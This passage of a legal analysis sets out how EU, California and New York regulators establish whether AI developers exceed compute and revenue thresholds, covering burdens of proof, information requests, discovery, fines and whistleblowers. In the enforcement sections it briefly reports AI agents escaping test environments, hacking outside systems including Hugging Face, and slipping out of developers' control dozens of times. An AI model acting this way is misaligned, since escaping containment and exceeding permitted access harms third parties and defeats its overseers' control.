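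Supporting evidence should include benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the provider has not finished training. Providers can extrapolate these forecasts from smaller models they train. The Commission also strongly advises providers to submit details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, and expected use of tools.

A provider submits its arguments with its notification, so it may have to describe the limits of a model that does not yet exist, and it has an interest in forecasting low scores. The Commission guards against this by making acceptance conditional. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that its information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

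To rebut the presumption, a provider must present arguments that "manifestly" call it into question, a demanding standard that EU courts have already considered under other laws. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. It must also give reasons for its final decision. *EU AI Act*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, nevertheless concludes that the Commission has broad discretion over these rebuttals.

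Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide, and the provider's duties continue while it contests the classification. If the company's training run uses compute evenly over 90 days, the model passes 10^25 floating-point operations on day 75, and the heavier duties apply from then. They end only when the Commission notifies the company that it has accepted the company's arguments. If that happens on day 200, the company will have had to meet the duties for 125 days.

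### Who has to prove what

A provider can dispute the compute figure, or accept it and dispute what it implies about the model's capabilities. The presumption concerns only capabilities. If a provider calculates its training compute as 9 × 10^24 FLOP and doesn't notify, neither Article 51 nor Article 52 requires it to prove that its calculation is right. If the Commission suspects the true figure is 1.4 × 10^25, it would have to establish this before it could fine the provider for failing to notify. This follows from the wording of the Act, but a court might let the Commission draw conclusions from a provider's missing or evasive records.

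Once both sides agree that the figure exceeds 10^25, the presumption applies and the burden moves to the provider.

| Point in dispute | Who has to show it | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model that the provider has notified is above 10^25 | Provider, in its notification | Compute estimate and method |
| A model that the provider has not notified is above 10^25 | Commission | Training records, answers to information requests, employees |
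| A model above 10^25 lacks high-impact capabilities | Provider | Benchmark scores, forecasts, design details |
| A model at or below 10^25 is equivalent to the most advanced models | Commission | Capabilities, size, data, number of users |

### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model whose provider failed to notify it. It can also designate a model based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission. According to Quinn Emanuel's memo, those criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the number of registered users.

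The Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII without proving that it exceeded 10^25 operations. If a provider conceals its chip-hours, the Commission can rely on the model's capabilities and number of users. The heavier duties then start only when the provider hears of the decision, whereas designation for failure to notify applies them from the moment the model met the condition. The Commission would therefore find it hard to punish a provider designated under Annex XIII for the period before the decision.

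Annex XIII also matters for developers who train capable models with relatively little compute. Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations performs as well as the best models. Article 51 appears to classify it as a model with systemic risk, because the capability condition does not depend on compute. But the Commission has so far tied the notification duty to the compute threshold and, for modified models, to the compute used in the modification. Under the guidelines, the provider wouldn't have to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model on its own.

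A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation six months after the decision, so a provider whose model was designated on 1 March 2027 could ask from 1 September. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52 offers no such reassessment to a provider designated for failing to notify. That provider may also have missed its chance to contest the presumption, since the Act allows a provider to present its arguments "with its notification". The provider could still challenge the decision in court. A provider with a weak case on compute but a good one on capabilities is therefore much better off notifying on time and contesting the classification.

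The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. As of early December 2026, no list appears to be public, and neither does any notification, rebuttal or designation. Secrecy is easier to justify for a model that a company has planned but not announced than for one already on sale, whose entry would need to give little more than its name. Without a list, a researcher who estimates a model's training compute at 4 × 10^25 floating-point operations can't tell whether its provider has notified the Commission, persuaded it to exclude the model, or said nothing.

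### The records behind the figure

The Act also requires most providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this covers the model's architecture, its training process and data, and the computational resources and energy used. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see the documentation. It could supply the inputs for either method of estimating compute.

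Providers that follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the Act, can use its *Model Documentation Form*. The form marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Providers send items to the AI Office only on request, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose. The AI Office therefore doesn't learn how much compute a model used just because the provider has filled in the form.

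Open-source models create a gap in these records. The Act exempts their providers from keeping technical documentation for the AI Office if the licence and published information meet certain conditions and the model doesn't have systemic risk. A provider that wrongly believes its open model took 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have no formal compute record that would reveal the mistake. Under the guidelines, any provider estimating its compute should document its assumptions, but the guidelines aren't binding. It would make sense to require a compute record for open models near the threshold, regardless of the licence.

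### Whether the Commission's powers reach a provider that denies being covered

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. The request must state what information the Commission wants, why, and by when, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provider must supply the information and remains responsible for it even if its lawyers reply on its behalf.

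The duty to notify is part of the Act, so the Commission can ask for token counts, chip-hours and compute budgets from a provider that denies being in the top class.

If the provider's answers are insufficient, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, but only if the model is already classified as having systemic risk. If a provider disputes that its model meets the threshold, the Office would therefore have to rely on its power to assess compliance.

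The European Commission adopted procedural rules on 20 July 2026 that cover these evaluations. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may demand access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including everything the provider's employees can access. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did.

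This access would help with only part of a compute calculation, since the weights reveal a model's size but not the number of tokens or chip-hours used to train it. The regulation names the infrastructure that hosts the model, not the cluster that trained it. The Commission would therefore probably learn more about training compute from a well-drafted information request than from testing the model.

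The powers are weaker if a company denies having a general-purpose model. Articles 91 and 92 apply to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", so a company could refuse to answer by arguing that it isn't one. The Commission would then have to justify its request by showing that the model is general-purpose. For a public chatbot, it could do so by using the product, since the legal definition depends on the model's generality and the range of tasks it can perform. In a memo, Quinn Emanuel says it expects litigation over which models are general enough to qualify.

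The Act is harder to apply to an undisclosed model. It excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The guidelines, however, treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Under that reading, the Act covers a laboratory that uses a secret model to run a service for customers, even if no customer can access the model directly. A laboratory that uses the model only for experiments has a stronger argument that the Act does not apply.

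The Commission's information requests are useful only after it knows whom to ask, so someone must first discover the undeclared model. Erben and colleagues discuss whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters as ways to detect undeclared training runs.

### Fines and the procedure for imposing them

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider for ignoring an information request, giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or refusing access for an evaluation. It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. For one with €200 million, 3 percent is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million.

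The fine for a false answer is separate from the fine for failing to notify. Suppose a provider tells the Commission that its model took 9 × 10^24 operations, but the true total is 1.4 × 10^25, which is 56 percent higher and well outside the 30 percent margin. The Commission would still have to show that the provider lied or was careless, and a documented method would be the provider's best defence. A provider that had left out a whole stage of training would have a much weaker defence.

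Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The implementing regulation limits the reply to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence, so a provider can attach its training logs. The provider can also see the Commission's file. If documents in it contain another company's secrets, the Commission can show them only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance. This could matter if the Commission used a competitor's chip utilisation to challenge a provider's estimate.

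The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if it continues, from the day it stops. Each formal step in an investigation restarts the period, normally up to a limit of ten years. Failure to notify seems to count as continuing conduct, so the period may not begin until the provider notifies. In urgent cases the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

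The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It covers evaluations and fines but does not provide a procedure for contesting a classification or designation under Article 52. For rebuttals, the guidelines refer to the Commission's general rules of procedure and established principles of EU law.

### The 10^23 line and modified models

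The guidelines treat 10^23 operations as the approximate compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. Such a model reaches 10^23 operations, by the short formula, after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more tokens than Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

This test is only indicative. Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if it took 10^24 operations to train, while a model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is covered if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

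Another threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission generally treats such a company as the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's published total is 3.8 × 10^25, so the one-third threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25, and the company is well below it. If Meta had published nothing and the company could not estimate the total, the guidelines would substitute the threshold for the model's class, which is 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24, so the same fine-tuning would make the company a provider of a model with systemic risk.

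An original developer that keeps its compute figure secret can therefore bring customers who modify its model under the Act. Customers have a reason to ask for the figure before they begin, although the rule does not require the developer to provide it. When the Commission issued the guidelines, few modifications were large enough to qualify, and it said the rule was mainly for the future.

A company that qualifies has to document only its own changes and the new training data, but if the original model has systemic risk, the company must also meet the safety duties for the modified model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear which company made the modification. The Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding this.

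### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but the AI Office had already been talking to providers for a year. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers to start with technical discussions and use formal powers if the discussions prove insufficient. This approach depends on providers being willing to talk. OpenAI and Anthropic talked to the Commission that summer, after their AI agents had hacked outside systems during tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

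The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. An article on the legal news site Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The recipients included more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

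Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about model safety and security, independent testing and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in the AI Office's informal discussions. It asked for those summaries and for an account of how the companies comply with EU copyright law. The Commission has not named the recipients.

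Neither set, as Mondaq describes them, asked for training compute. But Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties, so the AI Office must already have had a view of which recipients provided such models. It evidently also identified dozens of companies that had not joined its discussions, which is some evidence that it can find providers without waiting for them to come forward, at least when their models are public.

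The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply was optional. According to Mondaq, companies may decline to answer simple requests about certain AI systems (the products built from models), although they can be fined for a false answer. Providers of general-purpose models, however, must supply the information under Article 91 and can be fined under Article 101 for ignoring a request.

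The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. The Act gives these companies a right to complain about a model's provider, but they rarely know how much compute the provider used. The whistleblower tool is more promising for threshold disputes, because an engineer may know that figure or know of a training run the provider never disclosed.

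In October 2026 the Commission sent further requests to Anthropic and OpenAI about the hacking incidents. It received their replies on 24 November, according to the French technology site KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

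These cases concern how the companies assessed and controlled risks, and the reports mention no dispute about compute. However, the cases could settle whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market, according to *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market.

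That answer does not fit well with the Commission's guidelines, under which providers should notify before they start training a model for the European market. If a court held that the Act's duties begin only at release, providers could argue that the Commission has no power to demand a compute estimate for an unreleased model. The Commission could reply that Article 52 covers models that "will" meet the threshold, which would make little sense if providers never had to notify before release.

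## California: developers classify themselves and the state must prove coverage in court

Under SB 53, a California developer works out for itself whether the law applies. It doesn't have to notify anyone that it has crossed the compute threshold, and if it decides that the law doesn't apply, it has nothing to file. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to carry out a "threshold analysis" and keep it up to date, but SB 53 doesn't require them to show it to the state. If the Attorney General disagrees with a developer's conclusion, the only way to collect a penalty under the act is to sue and prove that the developer meets the definitions.

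### The wording of the definitions

The definitions in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) build on one another:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".
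- A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that also exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold.

The word "integer" prevents a developer from arguing that operations on whole numbers don't count.

A company must have started training to count as a frontier developer, so a plan alone isn't enough. If a company has budgeted 2 × 10^26 operations for a run that starts in March 2027, the run doesn't affect its status until then. In the EU, the company might have to notify the Commission before the run starts.

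The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer halfway through a run could argue that no frontier model exists yet. That argument would probably fail, because it would give the words "initiated" and "intends to use" elsewhere in the definitions almost no effect, and courts must construe the act liberally.

The definition of a frontier developer also seems to exclude most companies that fine-tune someone else's model. Suppose a start-up takes an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The result is a frontier model, because the model's total includes the original training run. But the developer definition refers to the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, and the start-up used only 10^24 operations.

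### Proving what a developer intends

For a finished run, the state needs to prove only the total compute used. While training is under way, it also matters how much compute the developer intends to use, especially if the developer has more than $500 million in revenue and is training its first model of this size. If such a company already qualifies as a large frontier developer, it must publish a safety framework covering its frontier models without waiting for release. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties during training because their transparency report is due only at release.

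The best evidence of intention is a training plan that gives the model's size and the amount of data. By the short formula, a plan for 600 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens comes to 1.08 × 10^26 operations. A company that approved that plan and started the run would struggle to deny that it intended to cross the threshold.

A chip reservation is weaker evidence. A company that reserves 50,000 H100 chips for 100 days and runs them at 40 percent utilisation can perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, but it would cross the threshold only if it used at least 59 percent of that capacity on a single model. A budget in dollars is weaker still, because the state also has to know what the company paid per chip-hour and how much of the money it spent on experiments or on serving customers.

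A developer's status can also change with its plans. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations but abandons it at 6 × 10^25. Since "intends" is in the present tense, the company seems to have been a frontier developer until it dropped the plan, and a dated record of the decision would show when its status ended. The question is harder if a developer sets a target of 9.8 × 10^25 but keeps the option of training for longer. SB 53 doesn't address conditional plans, so a court would have to decide from the company's emails, forecasts and past runs whether it expected to stop at the target.

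### What published documents reveal

None of the documents that SB 53 requires has to state a compute or revenue figure. A frontier developer's transparency report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers add summaries of their risk assessments and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally. Incident reports cover what happened and when, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

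The act doesn't require anyone to keep training logs. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but these documents don't include training logs.

Audits are unlikely to help the state establish coverage either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. That requirement would have applied only to companies within the law's scope, so a developer that thought it was outside would have had no reason to arrange an audit. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

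A published framework suggests that a company considers itself a large frontier developer, but it is modest evidence on its own because the Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. A framework also needn't name a model, so it may not help prove that a particular model crossed the threshold. A transparency report is better evidence on that point because it concerns a specific release.

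An explicit statement, such as "we publish this as a large frontier developer under SB 53", would be much stronger evidence. Sections 1220 and 1222 of California's Evidence Code let the state use a party's own statements against it, including those of people authorised to speak for it. Such statements, called admissions, aren't conclusive. The company could still explain that it had published out of caution or relied on an early estimate that turned out to be too high.

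### A case against a developer that denies being covered

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in June 2026 and publishes neither a framework nor a transparency report. The company and its affiliates had $800 million in combined revenue in 2025. The company says training took 8 × 10^25 operations, but the Attorney General suspects the true figure is 1.3 × 10^26.

The Attorney General can start with an investigative subpoena. Sections 11180 and 11181 of the Government Code let the heads of state departments investigate possible violations of law and demand documents, written answers and testimony before filing a case. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court upheld this power and accepted that an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, provided it has authority over the subject and its demand is specific and relevant. The Attorney General therefore doesn't have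 to show that a company is a frontier developer before asking about its compute. The European Commission, by contrast, can send its information requests only to the provider of a general-purpose model.

A subpoena doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In late September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents involving its models (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bonta sued about seven weeks later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had supplied only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

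According to the same complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, so the inquiry did produce some information. A demand for one model's compute total and the calculation behind it would be narrower than a demand for every security incident, so the company would find it harder to object that the demand was too broad. If the company still refused, the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance under section 11187 of the Government Code.

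To win a penalty under SB 53, the state would then have to prove four things:

| What the state must prove | Likely evidence |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's model is a foundation model | The product itself, descriptions of its training data |
| The company used more than 10^26 operations to train it | Training logs, token counts, chip-hours, cloud bills |
| The company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in 2025 | Audited accounts, ownership records |
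| The company failed to publish a required document | Its website |

The state can file suit before it has all this evidence. In its complaint against OpenAI, for example, it makes its allegations "based on information and belief". But under section 446 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a defendant sued by the state must normally verify its answer, so a developer disputing the compute figure would need someone to deny it under oath.

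California may have less time to sue than the European Commission, which has five years. SB 53 sets no deadline, and section 340 of the Code of Civil Procedure generally allows one year to sue for a penalty owed to the state. The Attorney General might therefore have to sue over a June 2026 release by June 2027, although the state could argue that the violation continues while the documents remain unpublished.

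### Getting the logs and calculating the total

Once the case begins, both sides can demand relevant evidence through discovery. The Code of Civil Procedure would let the state request training logs and financial accounts (section 2031.010) and make the company produce its most knowledgeable witness (section 2025.230). The company's internal threshold analysis might be confidential legal advice if its lawyers prepared it, but that confidentiality wouldn't cover the underlying logs.

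The state could also ask the company to admit that training took more than 10^26 operations. Under section 2033.410, an admission would settle the point for that case, unlike a statement in a published framework. If the company denied it without good reason and the state later proved it, the company could have to pay the state's costs of proving it under section 2033.420. If the company disobeyed a court order to produce its logs, section 2023.030 would allow the judge to treat the disputed fact as established, even if no one had calculated the total compute.

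More often, each side would call an expert. Suppose the logs show 91 million H100 chip-hours. Using the chip's 16-bit peak speed, the result depends on utilisation:

- at 25 percent, training took about 8.1 × 10^25 operations
- at 31 percent, it took almost exactly 10^26
- at 40 percent, it took about 1.3 × 10^26

The experts would therefore argue about whether the chips ran above or below 31 percent of their peak speed. An industry average would be poor evidence for such a narrow question. Sections 801 and 802 of the Evidence Code require experts to have a reasonable basis for their opinions, and in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) the California Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude speculative opinions. The state's expert would want records of how many tokens the company processed each second, or the number of tokens and active parameters for an architecture-based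 estimate.

The state has the burden of proof under section 500 of the Evidence Code, but the usual civil standard in section 115 is only a preponderance of the evidence, which means the fact is more likely true than not. If the evidence persuades the court that there is a 60 percent chance that training took more than 10^26 operations, the state has proved that point, even if an expert can't rule out a total below the threshold. Since SB 53 allows no margin of error, even a best estimate of 1.02 × 10^26 could be enough if the court found it reliable.

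### Trade secrets

The company would probably argue that its logs contain trade secrets, since they could reveal the model's size, its training data and how efficiently the company uses its chips. Section 1060 of the Evidence Code protects trade secrets unless that would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a California appeal court held that the party seeking a trade secret must show that it needs the information to prove a material part of its case. The Attorney General could easily show this for compute records, because the claim fails without proof of how much compute the company used.

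A judge would more likely limit access to the evidence than withhold it. Section 2031.060 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows protective orders, which could restrict the logs to lawyers and outside experts. Court rules also allow judges to seal sensitive records in some circumstances. A hardware-based estimate would reveal less about the model's design. However, in this example the state would need a reliable utilisation figure, and the company might have to disclose some of the design to contest that figure.

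Developers may also raise constitutional objections to disclosure. xAI has sued in federal court to block a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets and compels speech, according to Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI. A court order giving a few experts confidential access to training logs is easier to defend than a requirement to publish.

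### Honest mistakes and small developers

If the state wins, the court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An honest miscount wouldn't excuse the company from its duty to publish, because SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to its ban on false or misleading statements. The court might still set a lower penalty if the company acted in good faith.

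Lying about compute isn't clearly a violation of SB 53. The ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it and, for large developers, compliance with the framework. A false claim that a model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train doesn't, on its face, concern any of these, although the state could argue that the developer was using the figure to mislead people about the model's risks.

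SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If the company in the example had $400 million in revenue, it would still have to publish a transparency report, but the state couldn't collect a penalty under the act if it didn't. The Attorney General could instead try suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A list of penalties from the California Attorney General gives the maximum as $2,500 per violation, and a court can also order the company to comply. If each unreported release counted as one violation, four releases would cost a small developer at most $10,000, compared with $4 million for a large one under SB 53. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people affected, which could raise the $10,000 maximum considerably.

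The state would still have to prove that the small company crossed the compute threshold, because a company below it has no duty to publish. A developer based elsewhere might also dispute whether California can regulate it. According to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models*, SB 53 isn't expressly limited to companies based in the state, and California will probably apply it to those that sell AI products there.

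### Employees who know the figure

An employee could give the Attorney General the compute or revenue figure long before discovery begins. SB 53's main protections would cover that employee only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" and have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk.

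In the example, a member of the company's safety team who reported a total of 1.3 × 10^26 operations would have a good claim to protection, because the company had released the model without publishing anything and the figure was evidence of a violation. An engineer who ran the training cluster might know the figure better but probably wouldn't qualify, because running a cluster isn't managing safety risks. A data-centre contractor wouldn't qualify either, because legislators removed contractors from the protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

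The engineer could rely instead on the general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 expressly preserves. But a compute figure doesn't always give an employee reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law. Suppose a company with $100 million in revenue is halfway through a run that will use 1.3 × 10^26 operations. It has no duty to report its compute or to publish anything before release. An employee who disclosed only the planned total would reveal that the company was a frontier developer, but not that it had broken the law. Neither law clearly protects that report, although it would be one of the most useful the state could receive. A simple amendment could protect any good-faith report to the Attorney General about whether a developer meets the thresholds.

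Employees can also sue their employer for retaliation. Under SB 53, the employee must show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The act's protections bind only frontier developers, so an employee suing under it may also have to prove that the company used, or would use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The first court ruling on the threshold could therefore come from an employment dispute rather than a case brought by the state.

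### Disputes since January 2026

As of early December 2026, no public case appears to have depended on whether a developer met SB 53's thresholds. In the best-known allegation under the act, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February without certain safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't.

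Coverage wasn't part of that argument. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", which suggests that it considers itself covered. But the statement is not a clear admission, because a company outside the act could also say it complies. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The November lawsuit against OpenAI followed a July attack in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's public response that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. In that response, OpenAI didn't dispute that it was a frontier developer, and it had little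 reason to, since neither cited law has a compute or revenue threshold. Whether SB 53 covers OpenAI would matter if the state argued that the company's conduct was unlawful because it violated SB 53. The state can avoid that issue by arguing instead that the conduct was unfair, fraudulent or a public nuisance.

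## New York and Illinois: developers register with the state

New York, unlike California, requires large frontier developers to register with the state. From 1 January 2027, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) sets the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's act. Each developer still decides for itself whether it meets them, but New York publishes the names of the companies that file, so anyone can see which companies have not filed.

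### What the disclosure statement contains

Section 1428 of the General Business Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the statement to give:

- the developer's identity and every name it does business under
- the addresses of its main office and each office in New York
- its major owners
- a contact person for official inquiries, and two backups

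A privately held developer, or one with a privately held ultimate parent, must name in its statement everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the statement lists only owners of 50 percent or more.

By filing, a company in effect states that it exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds, but it gives no figure for either. The ownership details help a little with checking revenue, because a majority owner probably controls the developer and so counts as an affiliate, whose revenue is included. They don't identify the developer's subsidiaries or sister companies, whose revenue also counts.

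A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. A developer whose revenue or training compute doubles doesn't have to renew early for that reason, because it never reported either figure.

New York charges large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the scheme's running costs but does not define what the shares depend on. The state budget allocates $10.4 million to carry out the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If eight companies split that sum equally, each would pay $1.3 million; with nine, each would pay about $1.16 million. Registered companies therefore have a small financial reason to report a competitor that should have registered, and their engineers could estimate its compute better than most outsiders.

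An outsider can't tell from the published list why a company is missing. The company's compute or revenue may be too low, it may not develop or offer its model in New York, or it may be breaking the law. The act also exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and the work of Empire AI, a research consortium.

The names on New York's register could help California, which has no register but defines a large frontier developer the same way. If a company files in New York and then denies in a California court that it meets the thresholds, California could use the filing against it as an admission.

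### The office and its portal

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the register. The office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. In September 2026, the governor appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, Gilman was DIGIT's first full-time hire, although department staff with technology and cybersecurity experience were already working on the act.

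DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the department instructs a developer to set up access, confirm that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submit the disclosure. The developer must also file summaries of the risks from using its models internally, within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The article doesn't mention any question about compute or revenue. The portal is behind a login, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out, so the public can't see whether the form requires more than section 1428 lists.

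National Law Review advises companies to write a "coverage memorandum" recording their compute assumptions, affiliate revenue, connections to New York and any exemption they rely on. The act doesn't require one, but if a company has written one, it would be the first document for DIGIT to request, because it would show the company's grounds for not registering.

### A department hearing or a lawsuit

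To penalise an unregistered developer, DIGIT can hold a hearing under section 1428, or the Attorney General can sue under section 1427, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026).

| | Hearing at the Department of Financial Services | Civil action by the Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Violations covered | No current disclosure statement, false information in one, unpaid share of costs | Missing or inadequate required documents, certain false statements, unreported incidents, breaches of the developer's own safety framework |
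| Who decides | The department | A court |
| Penalty | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Ways to get records | Subpoenas in the hearing | Subpoenas before suing, discovery afterwards |

A developer could face both, because section 1428 adds its penalties to any others under the act. It's less clear whether the Attorney General could sue over the disclosure statement alone, because section 1427 covers documents that a developer must "publish or transmit", while section 1428 requires the developer to "file" the statement. Filing through a portal is transmission in any ordinary sense, but the Attorney General would have a simpler case over a missing safety framework, which every large frontier developer must publish.

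The hearing provision's penalties apply to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. A developer could argue that no such thing exists, but a court would probably take the phrase to mean a large frontier developer's frontier model, because otherwise the penalties would apply to nobody.

The state has to prove its case in either an administrative hearing or a lawsuit. At a hearing, Section 306 of New York's State Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of proof on whoever started the proceeding, unless another statute provides otherwise. In a lawsuit, the Attorney General would need a preponderance of the evidence, as in California.

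The larger difference between a hearing and a lawsuit by the Attorney General is how a court treats the evidence. A company that loses a hearing can challenge the decision in court under Article 78 of the Civil Practice Law and Rules, but the court asks only whether substantial evidence supports it. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, described this standard as less than a preponderance in *300 Gramatan Avenue Associates v. State Division of Human Rights* (1978). Suppose one expert calculates 1.1 × 10^26 operations and another 9 × 10^25, both using sensible methods. If the department believes the first, the court would probably uphold the finding even if the judge preferred the second. In a lawsuit by the Attorney General, the court would weigh both calculations itself.

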